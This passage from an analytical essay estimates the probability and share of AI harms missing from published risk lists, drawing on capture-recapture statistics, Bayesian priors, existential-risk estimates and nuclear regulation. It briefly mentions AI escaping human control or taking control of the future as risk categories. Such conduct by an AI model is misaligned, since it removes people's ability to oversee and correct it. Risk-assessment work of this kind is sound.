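Copying has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose whoever wrote the 15-item list adds five harms from the 20-item list. The lists now have 20 harms each and share 15, so the estimated total falls from 30 to about 27. The estimated number of harms on neither list falls from five to fewer than two, although nobody has found a new harm.

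This is a serious problem for AI, because many authors compile their lists from earlier ones. Slattery and colleagues count 20 of the documents as surveys of existing literature and seven as systematic reviews. Six have a first author from DeepMind.

Critch and Russell's list causes the opposite error. They wrote about harm to whole societies, while NIST, the American standards body, wrote about generative AI in general, so the two lists share only one subdomain and the formula predicts far too many missing subdomains. Lists whose authors divide the subject between them would cause the same error. For example, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both the 2016 list of accidents and the 2018 list of attacks, and the 2018 report explicitly left accidental harm to other researchers. If two lists didn't overlap, the formula would divide by zero. *drpop* (2021), which describes software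 for such estimates, requires lists that overlap but are not identical.

The simple method requires that the lists be independent and that all the harms be equally easy to find. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies a newer form of the method to deaths in Gaza, gives two more conditions for the simple one. The population must not change between the two counts, and the entries must be matched without mistakes. Lists of AI harms can fail all four conditions. Authors read one another's work, and bias is far easier to think of than the welfare of AI systems. New abilities create new harms between one list and the next. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may mean a model leaking its training data on one list and government surveillance on another.

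Unequal visibility usually makes the estimate too low, but *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that the bias can go in either direction. With more than two lists, statisticians can detect and correct for some copying. They still have to assume that a pattern found among recorded cases also holds for cases on no list, as *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) explains.

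The formula also gives every harm equal weight, however severe it is. The six subdomains missing from both the American and the Chinese list include software that works less well for some groups and AI with abilities that could cause mass harm. If an estimate finds that five harms out of 30 are unlisted, those five could make up 1 per cent of the total harm or 90 per cent.

### Harms that build up slowly

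The harms in the first table had to become visible within ten years of the earliest list, and within five years of DeepMind's. Most of them become visible quickly, as when a fraud victim finds the money gone or a judge looks up a case and finds that it doesn't exist.

A similar test of older technologies would have caught only some of their missed harms. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957, and doctors had linked it to birth defects by the end of 1961. But a historian who scored CFCs five years after they went on sale, or even forty, would have found no missed harm. A good early score for AI is therefore some evidence against a dominant harm that is missed at first but discovered within a few years, like thalidomide's, but almost no evidence against one that takes decades to discover, like the damage to the ozone layer.

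The effect on the miss rate can be large. Let *f* be the share of dominant harms that appear quickly, with separate miss rates for quick and slow harms. Then

miss rate = f × (rate for quick harms) + (1 − f) × (rate for slow harms)

Suppose that half of dominant harms are quick and that the lists miss 20 per cent of those. The overall miss rate is then 10 per cent if the lists miss no slow harms and 60 per cent if they miss all of them. More evidence about quick harms would not narrow that range.

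People can still list a slow harm before it appears. DeepMind anticipated greater inequality, worse jobs and damage to creative professions, and the Repository's heading for loss of human autonomy includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". If one of these became AI's dominant harm, historians could count it as foreseen, as long as the entry was specific enough. Nobody can yet score such entries as hits or false alarms.

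Researchers can look for early signs of some slow harms. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. When these doctors worked without AI, they found a growth in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before they began using it. The study was not a randomised trial, and other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. But it took months rather than decades, and it measured a harm that several lists already contained. Researchers wouldn't know what to measure for a slow harm that is on no list.

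## How to set a prior on an unlisted dominant harm

Nobody can measure a slow harm that is on no list, but an analyst can estimate the probability that one exists. Comparing today's lists through capture–recapture won't provide that probability, because the method estimates the number of harms without considering their size. The analyst has to start from past technologies and then adjust for how AI differs from them. The calculations below use only illustrative inputs, to show how the method works and how much each disagreement changes the result.

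### Two quantities to estimate

Let *p* be the probability that AI's dominant harm over a stated period is missing from every risk list published so far. Let *s* be the fraction of AI's expected damage that comes from unlisted harms. A company needs *p* to decide how much to prepare for surprises, and an analyst needs *s* to correct a risk total.

The values of *p* and *s* can be far apart. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent, the dominant harm always causes 60 per cent of the damage, and every smaller harm is listed. Then *s* is 30 per cent.

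Now suppose *p* is only 20 per cent, but an unlisted dominant harm would do €10 billion of damage because nobody had prepared for it. If the dominant harm is listed, total damage is €1 billion, all from listed harms. The expected damage is then €2 billion from unlisted harms and €0.8 billion from listed ones, so *s* is 71 per cent. A surprise is less likely here than in the first example, but it accounts for much more of the expected damage.

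Both quantities also depend on the period. Slow harms add little to the total over five years, but the total over fifty years includes harms that are much harder to list today, because they would come from AI systems nobody has designed yet.

### A starting probability from past cases

Suppose a historian examines five past technologies and finds that the dominant harms of three were unlisted. The observed miss rate is 60 per cent, but five cases are too few for anyone to rely on that figure alone. A common approach is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely before the historian looks at any cases. Bayes' theorem then gives an average of

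starting probability = (misses + 1) / (cases + 2)

With a uniform prior, three misses in five cases give an estimate of 4/7, or 57 per cent. The prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary technologies, one a hit and one a miss.

The result is still very uncertain. On these assumptions, there is a 90 per cent chance that the underlying miss rate lies between about 27 and 85 per cent. A sixth case would raise the average to 63 per cent if it were a miss or lower it to 50 per cent if it were a hit.

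The historian should also compare technologies at the same age. A miss rate normally refers to lists made when a technology was introduced, but *p* refers to today's lists, made almost four years after ChatGPT came out. At that age, thalidomide was close to becoming a hit, while CFCs were still decades away. If comparing at the same age turned one of the three misses into a hit, the starting probability would fall from 57 to 43 per cent.

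### Cases that are only partly comparable

An analyst who thinks a past technology resembles AI only slightly can count it as a fraction of a case. Each technology gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the formula becomes

starting probability = (total weight of misses + 1) / (total weight of cases + 2)

If all five cases get a weight of 0.5, the starting probability is 2.5/4.5, or 56 per cent, almost the same as before. Unequal weights matter more. Suppose the three misses are drugs and chemicals, with a weight of 0.3 each, and the two hits are general-purpose technologies, with a weight of 0.8 each. The starting probability is then 1.9/4.5, or 42 per cent. The analyst should choose the weights before finding out which cases are misses, since anyone who already knows can pick weights to suit a conclusion.

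People who believe that no past rate applies to AI would set every weight to zero, which leaves the answer wholly dependent on their prior. With a uniform prior, the formula then gives 50 per cent, but this is not evidence about AI. A prior equivalent to having seen one miss in ten cases would give 10 per cent with no past cases, and 27 per cent after counting all five in full.

### Adjusting for what is different about AI

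The next step is easier with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 4/7 corresponds to odds of 4/3, or 1.33. The analyst multiplies these odds by one factor for organised anticipation and another for open-endedness:

adjusted odds = starting odds × anticipation factor × open-endedness factor

Each factor is the share of technologies with unlisted dominant harms that have a given feature, divided by the share of technologies with listed dominant harms that have it. Suppose there are 20 technologies in each group. If people had made an organised search for the harms of 4 technologies in the unlisted group and 12 in the listed group, the anticipation factor would be 4/12, or 1/3. If 12 technologies in the unlisted group and 6 in the listed group had no fixed use, the open-endedness factor would be 12/6, or 2.

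With those factors, the odds become 1.33 × 1/3 × 2 = 0.89. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 0.89/1.89, or 47 per cent. The table also shows the results for an optimist, for a pessimist, and for a different coding rule that turns two of the three misses into hits.

| Anticipation factor | Open-endedness factor | *p* with 3 misses in 5 | *p* with 1 miss in 5 |
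|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1.5 | 29% | 11% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 47% | 21% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 73% | 44% |

Nobody has collected the forty technologies needed to measure these factors, so for now the analyst has to set them by judgement. They also have to describe how AI differs from the past cases the analyst has used. If those cases were mostly general-purpose technologies, the open-endedness factor should be close to 1, to avoid counting open-ended use twice. The anticipation factor should also be close to 1 if governments had searched in advance for the harms of most of those technologies.

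The factors may also depend on each other. Suppose an organised search halves the miss rate for harms from planned uses, from 30 to 15 per cent, but leaves the rate for unplanned uses at 70 per cent. If a quarter of dominant harms come from unplanned uses, the search lowers the overall miss rate from 40 to 29 per cent, which multiplies the odds of a miss by about 0.6. If three-quarters do, the rate falls only from 60 to 56 per cent, and the odds are multiplied by about 0.86. Someone who considers AI extremely open-ended should therefore expect an organised search to help less.

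### Which disagreement matters most

One way to compare the disagreements is to start from the middle estimate of 47 per cent and change one input at a time.

| Input | Range | *p* | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness factor | 1.5 to 3 | 40% to 57% | 2 times |
| Anticipation factor | 1/5 to 2/3 | 35% to 64% | 3.3 times |
| Misses among the five cases | 1 to 3 | 21% to 47% | 3.3 times |
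| Misses among three general-purpose technologies | 0 to 2 | 14% to 50% | 6 times |

The coding of past cases affects *p* the most. The last row replaces the five imaginary cases with steam power, electricity and the car, which include between zero and two misses, depending on what counts as a hit. Two people who agree completely about AI could still put *p* at 14 per cent and 50 per cent respectively because they disagree about coal smoke and road deaths.

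This ranking depends partly on the ranges chosen. Someone who thought the anticipation factor could be anything from 1/20 to 1 would find it mattered more than the coding. But historians could settle much of the coding dispute without waiting for AI's harms to appear, by agreeing on a rule and applying it to a larger sample.

### Correcting a risk total

An analyst who has added up the listed risks can estimate the full total from the unlisted share:

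total risk = listed risk / (1 − s)

| Unlisted share | Multiply the listed risk by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.43 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 70% | 3.33 |
| 90% | 10 |

For the invented plant whose list omits the explosion, the correct multiplier is 4.3. Real multipliers can be about as large. The fivefold gap for the Space Shuttle just before the loss of Challenger corresponds to an unlisted share of 80 per cent, or somewhat less if underrated scenarios are excluded.

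To get from *p* to *s*, the analyst has to judge how much worse things would be if the dominant harm were unlisted. Let *k* be the total damage in that case divided by the total damage if it is listed, and let *a* be the part of the damage that comes from unlisted harms when the dominant one is among them. If everything is listed otherwise, then

s = pka / (pk + 1 − p)

This example uses the middle estimate of 47 per cent for *p* and assumes that *a* is 80 per cent. If an unlisted dominant harm does as much damage as a listed one, *s* is 38 per cent and the multiplier is 1.6. If it does four times as much, *s* is 62 per cent and the multiplier is 2.7.

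If an analyst thinks the unlisted share *s* is equally likely to be 30 or 70 per cent, the expected total is 2.38 times the listed risk, the average of 1.43 and 3.33. Using the midpoint of 50 per cent would understate this, because it gives a total of only twice the listed risk. Uncertainty about *s* therefore raises the estimate.

The correction matters when somebody compares the total with a fixed limit or with the cost of a safeguard. Suppose the law allows a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000, and the listed risks add up to 0.4 in 10,000. The corrected risk is 0.57 in 10,000 if *s* is 30 per cent, which meets the limit, and 1.33 in 10,000 if *s* is 70 per cent, which exceeds it. The correction doesn't change which of two versions of a product is safer if they have the same unlisted share, because both totals are multiplied by the same number.

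### Published estimates for existential risk

Few people have published a number for dangers that nobody has identified. Those who have were writing about existential catastrophe from any cause, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. This differs from AI's dominant harm, and it is simpler because a single event would do nearly all the damage, so *p* and *s* are almost equal.

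In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines asking scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the risks he discusses. Physicists didn't discover fission until 1938, nobody at the time had built a computer or engineered a virus, and few scientists took global warming seriously.

By Ord's estimates, the natural dangers those scientists might have listed, such as asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics, have a combined chance of about 1 in 5,000 of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century. His figures for all risks add up to about 19 per cent, so the 1930 list would have covered about a thousandth of the danger. The comparison is rough, because the scientists would have listed risks for the period to 2030. They also never made such a list, and 1930 was an unlucky year to choose because several major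 discoveries soon followed.

Ord gives unforeseen risks from human activity a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century, the same as engineered pandemics. He gives AI a 1 in 10 chance. Unforeseen risks make up about 18 per cent of his total, a much smaller share than in 1930. Michael Dickens reports in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* that Ord went no higher mainly because he expects people to try harder to prevent such catastrophes in future.

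That reason would lower *s* for AI but not *p*. If researchers discover a harm in 2035 and prevent most of the damage, it will still have been missing from the 2026 lists.

In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 per cent over a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's later figure, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. They gave AI a range of 0 to 10 per cent. Their estimates for seven other risks add up to 0.03 per cent, and they did not estimate the remaining three. Unknown consequences therefore account for 77 per cent of the total estimated risk if the AI risk is zero, and 1 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

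Pamlin and Armstrong's category also includes some dangers that they named, so 0.1 per cent is not purely an estimate for unlisted ones. Vice mentions a video game so addictive that players die rather than stop, and experiments that make animals more intelligent than people. Pamlin and Armstrong argued that such risks look absurd individually but may be significant together.

#### Extrapolating from recent discoveries

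Dickens thinks the true figure may be higher than either estimate. He notices that the existential risks people have known about longest, such as asteroids, seem the least likely, while those that depend on future technology seem the most likely. If the pattern continues, people will discover even greater dangers as technology advances. He calls the argument compelling but says he is no more than 50 per cent confident in it, and he discusses four objections:

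- Superintelligent AI may matter more than any undiscovered risk, because it could take control of the future. A friendly one might also prevent the other catastrophes.
- People may already have found all the important risks, and be unsure only about how each would happen.
- New risks may look more likely only because people understand them poorly. Humans have survived about 2,000 centuries without an asteroid wiping them out, which is good evidence that the risk is small. No such record exists for a new technology.
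- People may work harder to prevent catastrophes by the time new risks appear.

Dickens finds only the argument about AI compelling, though he considers the one about future efforts reasonable. To test whether people have found all the risks, he tried to write a complete classification and gave up after about a dozen categories. One was extinction because people worldwide stop wanting children, which he thought was too vague for him to identify a cause or estimate its likelihood.

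His extrapolation is weak evidence about the size of AI's unlisted harms. Researchers have known about some of these risks for only a few decades, and the apparent trend rests on guesses about events that have never happened. The objection about poorly understood risks also deserves more weight than he gives it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord recalls that radioactive fallout was once the main reason for thinking nuclear war might end humanity. Researchers later concluded that fallout from even the largest Cold War arsenals would not have done so, but by then they were worried about nuclear winter.

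The history of nuclear war also helps explain why Ord's share for unforeseen risks is so low. A 1950 list that included "nuclear war" would have covered nuclear winter, but nobody could have used it to plan for crop failures. Similarly, Ord's entry for AI covers any way AI might escape human control. A reader of Dickens's post pointed out that few risks may fall outside such broad categories, while many specific ones within them remain undiscovered. The unlisted share would be higher than 18 per cent if risks were listed in the detail an engineer needs.

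### How nuclear regulators treat the remainder

Nuclear regulators don't put a number on *s*. *RG 1.174*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for plant owners who want to change the terms of their licences, says it is "difficult (if not impossible)" to work out the size of a risk that nobody has analysed. The commission relies instead on protections that work whether or not anyone has listed the accident.

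The most important is "defence in depth", which means several successive barriers between a fault and the public. The NRC describes four:

1. a strong design that can survive hazards and avoid setting off an accident
2. systems that prevent damage to the reactor core if something does go wrong
3. containment of the radioactive material if the core is damaged
4. protection of the public, for example by building plants far from cities and preparing to evacuate people

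A containment building can hold radioactive material whether the core melted because of a stuck valve, a fire or a fault nobody had imagined. The one at Three Mile Island kept most of the dangerous material inside even though the operators had misunderstood the accident, while Chernobyl had no comparable building.

The barriers help less if one event can disable several of them, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. The NRC therefore asks owners to keep backup systems independent and to use different designs. Pumps of different designs probably won't share a hidden fault, as identical ones may. The NRC also prefers built-in equipment to procedures and training, and asks owners not to strengthen one barrier while neglecting the others.

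Numerical limits also leave some room for error. If a change would raise the risk of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will normally consider it without asking for the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner must show that the total risk is below one in 10,000. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases.

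According to Drouin and colleagues, NRC staff look more closely at an application as its estimated risk approaches the limit, and least closely when the risk is about a tenth of the limit or less. Under the formula for *s*, a plant whose listed risk is a tenth of the limit exceeds the limit only if more than 90 per cent of its true risk is unlisted. If the listed risk is half the limit, an unlisted share above 50 per cent is enough to exceed it.

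Owners must also monitor the plant after a change and correct any problems. The NRC can apply stricter limits to make up for known omissions.

### How AI risk methods treat it

For AI risks that people neither know about nor understand, Wisakanto and colleagues similarly suggest repeating the assessment as the system changes and leaving an "ample buffer" in the estimated risk. A buffer is a less exact form of the multiplier 1/(1 − *s*), so choosing its size means making a judgement about *s*.

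They find that companies' current methods are poorly suited to unlisted harms. Benchmarks, evaluations and simulated attacks show only the least a model can do. If testers fail to make it write a working computer virus, they may have asked in the wrong way. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but the company may define that use so narrowly that the argument leaves out some of the risks.

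Wisakanto and colleagues also criticise many of these methods for assuming that harms will be uncommon and obvious, and that developers can patch them when they appear. That assumption may hold for a chatbot that gives out a dangerous recipe, but it would not have held for CFCs.

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. For example, an engineer may be able to prove that a reactor will shut down under specified conditions. AI developers can rarely offer such proof, because they train a model rather than design its inner workings piece by piece. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, they recommend updating risk estimates with each new incident and test result. The European Union's code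 of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies to model the risks their systems pose to society.

These proposals would do more to improve estimates of listed harms than to protect people against unlisted ones. A proof covers only the event somebody specified. AI's closest equivalent to a containment building is probably a limit on what a system can reach, such as networks, money or other people's computers. Such a limit reduces the damage from many faults, including ones nobody has described.

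### Decisions that depend on *p*

A company that is deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know only whether *p* is above the break-even point, which was 10 per cent in the earlier example of staged release:

break-even *p* = cost of the precaution / (damage from an unlisted dominant harm × fraction prevented)

The table adds three more precautions to that example, with invented figures. An unlisted dominant harm would again do €2 billion of damage.

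| Precaution | Cost | Damage prevented | Worth its cost if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | €20 million | 15% | 7% |
| Staged release | €100 million | 50% | 10% |
| Keeping the product easy to withdraw | €500 million | 80% | 31% |
| Delaying release by a year | €900 million | 60% | 75% |

With three misses in five, the three pairs of factors gave values for *p* of 29, 47 and 73 per cent. Incident reporting and staged release are worthwhile at all three values, and the delay is worthwhile at none, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree about these measures. They would disagree only about keeping the product easy to withdraw, which is worthwhile at 47 and 73 per cent but not at 29.

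However, the savings overlap. If staged release has already halved the damage, being able to withdraw the product saves €800 million instead of €1.6 billion, and its break-even point rises to 63 per cent. But most of these precautions also reduce listed harms, which would lower every figure in the last column.

Scenario-writing exercises such as the one Carpenter and colleagues propose reduce *p* itself by adding harms to the list. They are most valuable when *p* is high, because there is more left to find.

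Incident reports are useful for unlisted harms only if people can describe what happened in their own words. On a form with fixed categories, a hospital clerk would have to put a new kind of injury under an old heading or leave it out. Somebody also has to read the descriptions and look for similar cases.

A staged release must include enough people to reveal the harm. If a fault injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one case. A trial with 30,000 users has about a 95 per cent chance, though doctors might still mistake the injury for an ordinary illness.

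Staged release does little to reveal slow harms, so for those, being able to reverse the release matters more. That means not letting people download the model and making sure customers can manage without it. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could have its doctors read some scans unaided every week, so that it can switch the software off if a problem emerges years later.
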